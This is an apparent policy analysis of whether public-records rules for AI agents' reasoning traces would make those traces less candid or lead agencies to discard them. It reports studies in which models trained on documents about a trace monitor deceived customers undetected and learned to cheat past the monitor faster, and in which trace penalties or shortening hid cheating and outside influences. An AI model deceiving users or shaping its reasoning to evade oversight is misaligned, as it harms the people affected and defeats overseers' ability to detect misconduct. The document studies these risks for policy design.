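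Astra's traces were also less informative when nobody mentioned monitors. They were shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, which accounted for most of Astra's lower monitorability. In some tests on health questions, a planted opinion shifted Astra's answers while its trace gave a reason that looked independent of the opinion. But Astra's final answers in those tests acknowledged the opinion's influence more often than Sol's did, so a reply could mention the influence even when the trace omitted it.

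OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of traces caused these changes, and it is still looking for the cause. Astra's control increased along with its ability to solve problems without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could do math problems worth about 31 minutes of work with no trace, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. Traces can therefore become less useful without pressure from records laws or any other source. If they deteriorated after a state passed a retention law, it would be hard to tell whether the law had contributed.

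### What models learn from public documents

Developers train models on huge amounts of public text. A disclosure law would add the traces themselves to that text, along with writing about the practice, including the statute, the guidance, and news stories about what journalists found in the traces.

Haskins, Chughtai and Engels tested the first kind in 2026. They trained eight models on synthetic documents that taught them to behave badly, such as by concealing known product defects from customers. They made two versions of each model, one trained on more documents of the same sort and the other on documents describing a monitor that checked reasoning traces for this behavior and a developer that would shut down any model it caught. Neither version's training included examples of traces.

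In all eight models, undetected deception was more common in the version that had read about the monitor. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 3.1 to 50.9 percent of cases with a defective product. The effect was much smaller on a harder task that required the model to work out a multi-part command. On the steps that carried out the forbidden action, the monitor's detection rate fell by 7.4 percent, compared with 22.5 percent on the other steps. Models with more control over their traces, by OpenAI's measure, also tended to escape detection better.

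The researchers also trained gpt-oss-120b with a penalty for traces that revealed cheating, much as Baker and colleagues had. The version that had been given information about the monitor learned to cheat undetected about 40 percent faster. This is worrying because it suggests that public information about monitoring could help models learn to evade it sooner if developers later penalize traces that reveal cheating.

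Haskins and colleagues caution that their models read far more about monitoring, relative to everything else, than a real model would. The models may also have learned something simpler than evasion. One reader of the study suggested that the bad behavior involved a rule against revealing internal information to outsiders, and that the models might have extended this rule to a trace they now believed outsiders could read. The distinction matters little to a tenant, because the line is missing from the trace in both cases. It is more reassuring that the internet already contains a great deal about trace monitoring, including the AI companies' own reports, so a new statute would add little.

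Models pick up habits from earlier models' reasoning. Anthropic starts training new Claude models on transcripts from older ones, in a chain that goes back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research raises the same concern about OpenAI, which sometimes trains models on their predecessors' outputs.

Published government traces could enter training data in a similar way, although so far there are few for developers to collect. It is uncertain whether they would make models more or less candid. A large archive of candid traces might encourage candor, but if agencies had withheld every awkward passage, the archive would mostly contain examples of bland reasoning.

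### Training for shorter reasoning

Developers have a strong reason to shorten traces, since every token costs money. A retention law could add slightly to this pressure, because someone may have to read and redact each page an agency keeps. The pressure is on a trace's length rather than its content, so it might seem safer.

The October 2026 study by Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that shortening traces usually made them worse guides to how a model would decide similar cases, but its results on detecting a particular influence are more reassuring. The researchers trained three small open models by three methods: cutting off responses that exceeded a limit, giving the model a target length in each prompt, and rewarding correct responses that were shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. They then tested whether a monitor could still detect planted influences.

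When the planted influence was the user's opinion, the monitor did nearly as well as before, even with traces up to 70 percent shorter. Its score on g-mean², OpenAI's 0-to-1 measure of monitor performance, fell by no more than 0.08 for any model. Admitting that an opinion mattered takes only one sentence, which the models kept in their shorter traces.

The results were worse for medical questions with a misleading remark attached, such as a claim that most of the doctor's colleagues favored a certain answer. Moderate shortening usually lowered scores by 0.1 or less, but the tightest target, 512 tokens, lowered them by more than 0.2 for all three models. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

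The training obscured the influence differently in the two models. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the trace ignored the remark in 40 percent of responses, up from 6 percent before the training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the remark but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument, in 37 percent of responses, up from 11 percent. A housing agent that did the same would write that the dates ruled out good cause and that the building's history was consistent with this. The trace would still mention the history, but the tenant would have more trouble using that statement.

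The loss depended on how much the training had shortened a model's traces, not on their final length. An agency that set a single page limit for all its vendors would therefore probably do the most damage to the traces of the wordiest models. Other evidence on length is mixed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, one earlier study found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, while another found that penalties reduced monitorability in toy tasks. All of this work used small models, and the new study did not cover agents doing long tasks with tools.

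### How strong is the evidence for each link?

| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping traces changes models | None, and no mechanism without a further step | Not a real link by itself |
| Outsiders read the traces | Requesters have obtained many chatbot logs, but no published account mentions a trace | Plausible, not yet observed |
| Embarrassing traces bring complaints or liability | Chatbot logs have embarrassed officials, as in Kingsland, but the trouble fell on the city, not the developer | Indirect |
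| Developers respond by training on traces | Anthropic and OpenAI both did it by accident, and both say they try to avoid it | Good evidence that it can happen, none that complaints cause it |
| Heavy pressure hides bad behavior | Baker and colleagues, with later reproductions on open models | Strong |
| Light pressure hides bad behavior | OpenAI found no clear loss, but its tests could have missed a narrow one | Inconclusive |
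| Knowing about readers changes traces | OpenAI's tests of Astra and the experiments by Haskins and colleagues | Moderate, from artificial settings |
| Pressure to be brief hides influences | Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Moderate for severe shortening of small models, weak otherwise |

None of these studies tested a public records rule. The evidence is strongest on what happens after a developer decides to penalize traces, and weakest on whether public disclosure would lead it to do so. Developers have a reason to refuse, because they use the same traces to find out when their models are cheating. Disclosure is most likely to lead to misleading traces where that reason is weak, for example at a company that sells a small model for benefit decisions, does no safety monitoring of its own, and has just lost a customer over something in a trace.

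## Could retention rules change what agencies and AI companies keep?

A retention rule could also fail without changing how any model writes. An agency that doesn't want its traces read can arrange to have none, or only a harmless version, mostly through ordinary settings and contracts.

### Five ways to avoid keeping a trace

| Method | Possible now? | Evidence that officials do it to avoid disclosure |
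|---|---|---|
| Switch logging off | Yes, wherever logging is optional | None known for AI, but some have avoided taking minutes |
| Use a provider that returns no raw trace | Yes, on standard terms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | None known, and agencies get this by default |
| Keep only summaries | Yes | None known for AI, but a Canadian committee did something similar with recordings |
| Move the work to private accounts | Yes | Good for email and messaging apps, thin for AI |
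| Use a system that reasons without readable text | Partly | None known |

The simplest way to avoid retaining traces is to switch off the log. Under the National Archives memo, material that nobody captures is probably not a record, so a federal agency that never saved its traces might break no retention rule. Section 3101 would still require it to document its decisions adequately. By contrast, Access Info, which campaigns for the right to information, points out that most access laws do not require officials to document how they reach decisions.

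Government officials have done the equivalent with meetings. *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* (Worthy, 2025) cites a public inquiry into a renewable heating scheme in Northern Ireland, which revealed that officials had deliberately kept no records of meetings to frustrate information requests.

Keeping only summaries would look more respectable, because the agency would have something to show for each case. On May 16, 1989, the Canadian Blood Committee, which dealt with national policy on blood products, voted unanimously to destroy the recordings and transcripts of its executive meetings so that nobody could request them (Badgley, Dixon and Dozois, *In Search of the Chill*). That left only short records of decision, from which a later inquiry into the blood system learned of the vote. The police could not establish whether anyone had acted with criminal intent.

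If an agency never receives a raw trace, its motives are much harder to judge. An agency that rents Claude or a GPT model may simply want the best model available, and its contract would look like every other customer's. An investigator who suspected the agency of trying to avoid creating records would need the emails about the purchase.

The best evidence concerns the use of private accounts. Michael Gove, a British cabinet minister, was using private email for government business in 2012, and Worthy calls him the first of many ministers caught doing so. In 2022, the UK's information commissioner found extensive use of private channels at the health department but did not conclude that people used them to avoid records requests. During the pandemic, however, Vaughan Gething, who later became first minister of Wales, told colleagues that he was deleting a group's messages because "They can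 be captured in an FoI".

Officials can easily use a chatbot through a private account, since anyone can open one in a minute. An official's own ChatGPT history could still be a public record in North Carolina, by the reasoning that Coates' Canons applies to vendors' servers. But the agency has to rely on the official to hand it over, as Kingsland's city manager did, and other officials might not.

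An agency could also choose a system that leaves little reasoning to read, such as an ordinary chat model or GPT-6 Astra, whose traces are shorter and sometimes empty. Agencies have better reasons to choose a model, such as price or accuracy, so any resulting loss of records would mostly be accidental.

An AI company that expected judges to order the release of traces could refuse to supply them to governments or delete its own copies sooner. Anthropic's switch from full traces to summaries shows how easily a company can change its terms, though nothing suggests that records laws prompted it. But a company that needs logs for its own security, as Anthropic does for its strongest models, probably won't delete them just to spare a customer a records request.

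### What the Federal Reserve's committee did

The best measurements of how people respond to a record they can't avoid come from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but first they typed up a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy.

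Most members learned about the transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay and later extended the policy to new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought no outsider would read it with what they said once they knew it would be published.

Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage tested this in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They coded what each member said about interest rates at meetings from 1989 to 1997. At these meetings, Greenspan proposed a rate, the other members gave their views, and the committee voted.

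After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposal, even after the researchers controlled for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. As a check, the researchers also looked at the votes. Releasing the transcripts should not have affected these, because the Fed had always published them, and in their model it didn't.

The raw counts are harder to interpret. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, used the same data without 1993. Voting members voiced dissent in 48 of 325 opinions before the change (about 15 percent) and 27 of 320 after it (about 8 percent). Dissenting votes fell more steeply, from 35 to 13. Those votes had been public all along, so something besides the transcripts was probably reducing dissent. Meade and Stasavage's finding about speech depends on how well their controls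 accounted for that other influence.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to measure how members talked during the same years. They focused on the 19 members who were serving when the transcripts came to light. The table gives their results for the part of each meeting in which members debated what to do about interest rates.

| Measure (per member, per meeting) | Average change after the transcripts became known | Extra change for newcomers |
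|---|---|---|
| Words | +29.9% | +17.3% (not statistically significant) |
| Separate statements | −15.7% | −33.7% |
| Questions | −29.4% | −52.1% |
| Numbers mentioned | +44.6% | +77.8% |

Members spoke less often but for longer, and they asked fewer questions, which fits a move from conversation to prepared speeches. But these average changes could have other causes. The Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections, and the economy was also changing.

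The researchers therefore compared members with one another. A newcomer has more reputation to win or lose than a veteran, so publication should affect newcomers more. They estimated this equation:

y = α + δ + ηE + φ(T × E) + ε

Here y is a measure such as the number of questions a member asked at a meeting. α captures the member's usual habits, and δ captures anything affecting everyone at that meeting, including the state of the economy. E is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve system, and η is its ordinary effect. T is 0 before November 1993 and 1 from then on, and ε is what the other terms don't explain. The important number is φ, which measures how much the effect of experience changed once members knew about the transcripts. The last column of the table converts φ into the gap between a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of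 the earlier average.

Newcomers conformed more in the policy debate, keeping to a narrower range of topics and becoming less likely to dissent from Greenspan. But they also seem to have prepared better. In the earlier part of the meeting, where members presented their views of the economy after weeks of study, newcomers' use of numbers rose by 48 percent more than veterans' did, and they covered a wider range of topics.

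Hansen and colleagues weighed these effects by measuring how well the topics one member raised predicted what the others discussed later. By this measure, newcomers had more influence after 1993, including over Greenspan. The researchers concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity, though they did not claim that interest rate decisions had improved.

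A newer study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), assesses how publication affected decisions. It fitted a model of members' information, preferences and concern for reputation to data from 1970 to 2008. It estimates that publication reduced dissent on average but made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, mainly because they suppressed their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. Publication helped in recessions but did harm in booms. These results all depend on the model's method of inferring which policy was right, which is difficult for a model to do.

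The published record may also have missed some of the discussion. Greenspan had predicted that members would start settling matters in private before meetings. Swank and colleagues found that voiced dissent fell from 17 cases to 5 among the Fed's governors, who work together in Washington, but only from 31 to 22 among the presidents of its regional banks. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, later wrote that the real exchange of ideas happened at a board meeting the day before, which the regional presidents did not attend. This evidence suggests that some discussion moved into private meetings, but nobody measured how much private discussion took place before 1993. Hansen and colleagues found that their main results became stronger when they left out the governors, so private meetings can't fully explain those results.

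The comparison fits the AI agent itself poorly. Committee members had careers to protect and weeks to prepare. The housing agent has neither, so disclosure would not lead it to study the tenant's file more carefully. Any change in its writing would have to come through training or instructions.

The comparison with the FOMC works better for the people around the agent. A caseworker who knew that the tenant might read the trace could read it first, notice the line about Alder Court, and check the hospital letter again, which would be the equivalent of better preparation. The same caseworker might instead ask the IT department for a setting that saved no traces, whereas no individual FOMC member could stop the tapes from being kept. The pressure would also come sooner, because a FOIA deadline arrives in about four weeks and FOMC members had five years before anyone read their words.

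### Do access laws make officials write less down?

Most government work resembles the tenant's appeal more than an interest rate debate, and researchers who have studied ordinary departments have found much less evidence of a change. The feared change is usually called the *chilling effect*. Robert Hazell, who led several studies of Britain's Freedom of Information Act at University College London, divided it into three possible losses: less thorough advice from officials, less frank discussion among ministers, and poorer records.

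Hazell's team interviewed 100 people for its study of central government. Ministers strongly believed that the Freedom of Information Act had a chilling effect, while officials tended to be more balanced and knew that any given piece of advice was unlikely to be requested. Hazell told the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information that he had found no strong evidence that the Act directly caused such an effect (*Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell*, 2015). Records had got worse in places, but tight budgets and the move to electronic files could explain that.

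Other British findings are similar. Democratic Audit's *Disruptive or beneficial?* calls the effect a myth and attributes the decline in records to email and mobile phones. Local Government Lawyer's *MPs reject wholesale reforms to FOI regime despite "chilling effect" claims* reported that a parliamentary committee found very limited evidence on the question. Worthy, who also worked on this research, found that officials had if anything become more serious about keeping records, because they expected more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. Government bodies also did not rely more on the Act's two protections for policy discussions than before.

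But interviews are a weak way to detect this behavior, since few officials will admit to a researcher that they avoid writing things down. Worthy himself makes an exception for senior politicians, citing sparse minutes, private email and missing phones as signs of a chilling effect.

Canadian researchers have disagreed more sharply. In *Access Denied* (2000), Gilbert argued that federal departments had responded to the Access to Information Act of 1983 by delaying requests and changing the form and content of their documents. The article drew heavily on reports by Canada's information commissioners, who had complained for years about missing records. Badgley and colleagues objected that such accounts rarely proved that the practice was common.

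Archivists at Canada's National Archives then searched the files for proof that the Act had done damage, which they expected to find. They compared records from before and after 1983 in seven areas of government, looking at quantity, scope, content and how well the institution controlled them. The sample included the registration files of 24 aircraft, the files of seven public works projects, and the papers from two prime ministers' visits to Moscow, in 1971 and 1993.

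The archivists found no evidence that the Act had made the records worse. The files on the two Moscow visits were almost the same size and equally detailed. Officials had also kept writing down embarrassing things. One file on Banff National Park contained a memo about going ahead with the first phase of a project because a pending environmental assessment might delay the second.

This is better evidence than interviews, but the method favored a negative result. The archivists chose stable programs, and the law required some of the files, such as those on aircraft. They could examine only what departments had sent to the archive, so the sample could not include unrecorded conversations. The minutes of two committees did become shorter in the 1980s. The archivists attributed this mainly to administrative needs and the style of the note-takers, which is plausible but hard to prove.

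The British and Canadian findings are reasonably consistent. Officials keep writing routine files because they need them for their work, while politicians facing a controversial decision sometimes use a channel that leaves no record. For AI, this suggests that the tenant's case file is fairly likely to be preserved, and that prompts for a politically sensitive review of regulations are much less likely to be.

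Her trace is less likely to be kept than the rest of her file. A caseworker can send out denial letters for years without opening a trace, whereas an aircraft inspector needs last year's inspection report. Officials who want to hide other records have to do something, such as delete a message, but most traces from commercial models disappear unless someone arranges to keep them. An agency could therefore lose all its traces without anyone intending to hide anything.

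### Would the volume of requests lead to an exemption?

Legislators might also exempt traces from disclosure because records offices cannot keep up with requests. In *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the lawyer Adam Marshall reports that US federal agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025, up a million from a decade earlier, and that their backlog also reached a record. He adds that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request.

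AI is part of the reason. David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, concluded that at least 29 percent of the requests the Department of Education received in July 2026 were written partly or entirely by AI, up from almost none before 2025. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) summarizes that finding and also covers companies that collect records in bulk to sell to government contractors. Two of them each send about 180,000 requests a year. A third, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day, which over a full year would be more than twice the federal government's total.

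Some agencies are using AI to keep up with records requests. Almost 20 percent of those that answered a National Archives survey used AI or machine learning to process them, according to Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help ‘fight AI with AI’* (2026). The National Archives warned agencies not to substitute AI for a professional's judgment about exemptions, so a person would still have to check much of the work.

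Bulk requests for traces would add to agencies' workload. Suppose the housing agency decides 10,000 appeals a year, each with a five-page trace, and a company requests them all. If each page took two minutes to read and redact, the request would take nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a year's work for one employee. The tenant's own trace would take ten minutes. The burden is a serious argument against bulk disclosure, but hardly a reason to deny the tenant the trace from her own appeal.

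So far, state legislatures have mostly responded by restricting who can request records. California enacted a law declaring that AI systems are not members of the public. The law seems to have begun as a bill that also covers the state's laws on open meetings and environmental review, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Indiana now lets agencies charge requesters from other states, put residents first, and refuse requests that they suspect of scraping data. Transparency advocates worry that rules like these will also make requests harder for journalists, researchers and immigration lawyers, according to Newsroom America.

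Two Florida Senate bills from 2026 proposed exemptions that mention AI, but they concern the state's investigations of other people's AI, not the logs of AI that the state itself uses. *CS for SB 7030* (2026) would exempt information that the state's Department of Legal Affairs holds about violations involving companion chatbots. *SB 1346* (2026), a similar proposal on investigations of AI violations, died in committee in March. States pass many narrow exemptions with little publicity, so one for agencies' own AI logs could exist without national attention.

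Request volume alone probably won't lead to such an exemption while hardly anyone asks for traces. A scandal might lead to one if a published trace embarrassed an agency that could also complain of an overloaded records office. An exemption would at least give officials less reason to turn off their logs, but the tenant could no longer request the trace and would have to persuade a court to order its release.

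## How could a rule preserve traces without distorting them?

A records rule can lose information in two ways. Developers may train models to write blander traces, or agencies may arrange to receive no traces at all. Both risks depend on who may read the traces, how soon they may read them, and what developers may do afterwards. Lawmakers could choose among at least five designs:

1. Treat traces as ordinary records, which anyone may request.
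2. Exclude traces from the law as working notes, which the agency may delete.
3. Keep traces for a fixed period, but let only auditors and courts read them.
4. Let agencies discard traces, but require a specific statement of reasons and a complete tool-call log.
5. Keep traces and forbid developers to use them to train or select models.

The training ban restricts how developers use traces but doesn't determine who may read them, so it also needs an access rule. The table shows how each design would apply to the tenant's appeal, assuming the access rule for ordinary records.

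| Design | What the tenant could learn | What an auditor could learn | What a journalist could learn | What the design rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | The line about Alder Court, unless the agency withholds it as deliberative | How often traces mention a building | The same, slowly and after redaction | Renting a model that returns no raw trace |
| Working notes | What the letter contains, and perhaps the memory entry | Whatever the agency happened to keep | Prompts, letters and memory files | Leaving awkward reasoning in the trace |
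| Auditors and courts only | Nothing, unless she sues or an auditor tells her | How often traces mention a building | What the auditor publishes | Doing well in audits |
| Reasons and log | A reason for discounting her letter, and the note that the agent read | What the agent had in front of it, but not how it weighed it | The same, after redaction | Reasons that are easy to defend |
| Training ban | The same as for ordinary records | The same, from traces more likely to stay informative | The same as for ordinary records | Breaking the ban where nobody can check |

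### Ordinary records and working notes

Under the ordinary-records design, each trace an agency holds would take up staff time and might embarrass the agency, while a trace that stayed with the vendor would do neither. The rule would therefore have to require agencies to obtain traces as well as keep them.

This design is also the most likely to put training pressure on traces, because a complaint could reach the developer within weeks. A delay before bulk release would help. The Federal Reserve's committee publishes its transcripts after five years. After a similar delay, a developer would probably have replaced the housing agent's model several times and would gain little from training against old complaints. The tenant can't wait that long, so the delay should apply only to people who request traces from other people's cases.

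If the law excluded traces from public records as working notes, outsiders could not demand them. A developer would have no new reason to clean them up and could keep using candid traces for its own safety monitoring. But an agency could benefit from the exclusion without deliberately hiding anything. It would only have to let the agent weigh the evidence in its trace and write short letters, which is roughly how the software already works.

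The exclusion would also need to define a trace, which is difficult because some Claude models deliver progress updates in the same format as reasoning. Defining working notes by their use might work better, so that text loses its protection once the agent saves it to memory, sends it to another agent or shows it to an employee. The memory entry about Alder Court would then remain a record, and the tenant's neighbors could request it.

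### Reasons and a log instead of the trace

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required officials who cut off welfare benefits to state their reasons and indicate the evidence they relied on, though not in a full legal opinion. A stricter rule could make the housing agency respond to each document the tenant submitted. The agency would then have to address the hospital letter, for example by writing that the letter accounted for only five of the nineteen days.

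That statement could be accurate and still leave out Alder Court, but the log would make the omission easier to notice by showing that the agent had opened a memory file describing the building's letters as unreliable. The tenant could ask why the agency's reasons didn't mention the file, and an auditor could rerun the appeal without it, but neither would have the sentence "Give this one little weight".

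An agency could follow this design with a rented model, since its own software handles the tool calls. The design puts no direct pressure on traces, but they could come under some indirect pressure if developers trained models to write statements that hold up on appeal, because training on answers can also affect traces.

### What AI laws already require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to combining reasons with a log. It treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke those benefits. A European version of the housing agent would probably count as high-risk.

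Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, or monitoring its operation. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, which here is the housing agency. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Six months may be too short for a tenant whose case reaches a court a year later.

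These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them a few days before. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the housing agent, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm lists no change to what the logging duties require.

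Public authorities may have longer to bring existing high-risk systems into compliance. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified which systems benefit from this grace period.

The Act describes logs only as the automatic recording of events, which plainly covers tool calls but may not cover reasoning traces. The best argument for including traces is that logs should help identify risks to people's fundamental rights, and the line about Alder Court does that better than any tool call. But Article 12 lists the required contents in detail only for certain biometric systems, and that list covers items such as the time of each use and the database searched. A provider that logged every tool call and no reasoning would probably comply, at least until a court or a technical standard settled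 the question. White & Case reports that many of the standards are still in development.

Even a broad reading of "logs" might not cover the raw trace. If a software company builds the housing agent on a rented Claude model, that company is the system's provider and the agency is its deployer, but neither controls a readable trace. Anthropic does, but it has no duty under Article 19 as the supplier of a general-purpose model.

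The Act has elements of two other designs. Article 21 lets regulators ask providers for the logs, under confidentiality rules, which resembles a file for auditors only. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of those decisions. The delay to the high-risk duties covers only Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But the right depends on a high-risk classification made under Chapter III, so a tenant who relied on it before December 2027 could face a dispute over whether it applied yet.

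The EU's July 2025 voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets longer retention periods for different material. Developers that sign it keep their model documentation for ten years after a model's release. Those with the most advanced models also keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. That information could well include reasoning traces, because an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack would need them. The code doesn't require developers to keep the trace of an ordinary benefit appeal.

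US state AI laws mostly require companies to keep documents about a system, not records of each decision. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, required deployers to keep impact assessments and related records for at least three years, but legislators postponed it in 2025. California's law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years. Under the same law, the incident reports that developers send to the state are exempt from California's public records act.

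A California employment rule comes much closer to covering traces. Since October 2025, it has required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years. The term includes data used in or resulting from the application of such a system. A trace written while an AI system ranked job applicants arguably results from the system's application. The rule protects applicants and employees, so it wouldn't help the tenant, but its wording could be adapted to cover benefits.

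### Letting only auditors and courts read traces

A federal agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with a statutory right to see agency records, could read the traces under this design. Seven years would be a sensible retention period, because people generally have six years to sue the federal government.

The design would do little to help the tenant decide whether to sue. A judge could read the trace in private, but only after she had sued, and she doesn't know about the line in it that would make a lawsuit worthwhile. Lawmakers could require auditors who find an improper factor to notify everyone whose case it may have affected.

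AI companies have recently begun to allow restricted reading of their material. In October 2026, Anthropic started giving staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so evaluators see it and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

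Those redactions were extensive in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

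Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR raw traces from their internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Giving an evaluator good access therefore doesn't guarantee that the public will see much of the evidence.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report. On December 4, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that confidentiality was no reason to withhold the report from a committee that would not publish it, and asked for a copy by December 11. A records law could avoid such a dispute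 by specifying in advance who may read the records, including legislative committees, and having a judge decide contested redactions.

OpenAI's program began in November and is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the program's most detailed published terms on reasoning traces. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of models and may read their raw traces and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can request redactions of nonpublic information. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

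Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Under one of its terms, Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The same term would suit a public auditor well. The auditor could tell readers, for instance, that the vendor had supplied summaries for a third of the appeals.

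Restricting who can read traces reduces embarrassment but doesn't remove the pressure to train improper remarks out of them. If an auditor failed agents for such remarks, the developer would have the same reason to remove them as if a journalist had found them. An auditor should therefore grade agents' decisions, for example by rerunning appeals with a different address, and use the traces only to decide what to test.

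### Forty gigabytes a year

Suppose the housing agency decides 200,000 appeals a year and each trace is 50,000 tokens long, far longer than the tenant's few pages. At four bytes a token, the year's 10 billion tokens would take up about 40 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone, and seven years of traces would take up 280. Including full tool results could multiply this several times without making storage expensive.

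Traces take a long time to read and redact. A 50,000-token trace fills 75 pages, at three-quarters of a word per token and 500 words per page. If an employee needs two minutes to review and redact each page, one trace takes two and a half hours.

| Traces reviewed in a year | Number | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| One tenant's own | 1 | 2.5 hours |
| Those of 1 percent of tenants | 2,000 | 5,000 hours |
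| An auditor's random sample | 500 | 1,250 hours |
| All of them | 200,000 | 500,000 hours |

Reviewing every trace would take about 280 full-time employees, but few purposes require it. If 10 percent of all traces mentioned a building's reputation, a random sample of 500 would usually come within about three percentage points of the true figure, and the auditor would have to redact only what she published. AI could read the rest cheaply, though the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that its work needed checking.

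The agency has to write a statement of reasons in every case, whether or not anyone asks for one. At five extra minutes per decision, this would take nearly 16,700 hours a year. That is more than three times the hours needed to answer requests from 1 percent of tenants, but every tenant would get an explanation.

### Personal data in traces

The tenant's trace discusses her income and her hospital stay, and a longer trace might speculate about her illness or quote notes about her neighbors' appeals. All of this is personal data under European law, which covers opinions about a person as well as facts.

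The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organizations keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. A fixed retention period for audits and lawsuits is easier to justify under that rule than keeping traces indefinitely in case they become useful. The regulation also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include legal duties, public tasks and legal claims. If a statute required the agency to keep traces, a tenant probably couldn't make it delete the ones containing her data. White & Case reports that the EU's proposed changes to the GDPR are not yet law.

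Deletion from agent memory is harder to handle. A neighbor might reasonably want her false hospital letter removed from the notes the agent reads before each appeal. If the agency erased every copy, it would also erase the evidence of what the agent read in the tenant's case. The agency could remove the neighbor's details from the working file but keep the old version, with restricted access, until the tenant's deadline to sue had passed.

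Privacy law can also help someone obtain a trace. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The right covers automated decisions, so the housing agency could argue that its caseworker's signature excludes the tenant's appeal.

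In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 gives citizens and permanent residents access to records about themselves that an agency retrieves by name or personal identifier. Unlike FOIA, it has no general exemption for deliberative material. The tenant might obtain the line about Alder Court under the Privacy Act even if the agency could withhold it from a journalist. But the traces would probably fall outside the Act if the agency retrieved them only by the agent's session number. A retention rule could prevent this by requiring the agency to file each trace under the tenant's name.

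### Banning developers from training on traces

A ban on training models on their traces would let the public read the traces while preventing developers from responding by teaching models to write cleaner ones. Federal rules on AI contracts already include a weak version of this ban, which limits the use of agency data to train commercial models.

A developer could easily get around a ban on rewarding or penalizing the content of traces if the ban covered only the government's traces. After reading a news story about Alder Court, the developer could write a thousand fictional housing appeals and penalize any trace that mentioned a building. An effective ban would have to cover all traces, including those from fictional cases.

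The rule would also have to cover how a developer chooses which version of a model to release. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate versions. On average, their traces mention a building's reputation in 60 of every 100 appeals where it matters, with a standard deviation of 5 across versions. If the rates follow a normal distribution and the developer releases the version with the lowest rate, that rate will typically be about 51. The released model then discloses less than the average candidate, even though nobody has trained on a trace. The rate could fall further if the developer built the next generation from that version and selected in the same way.

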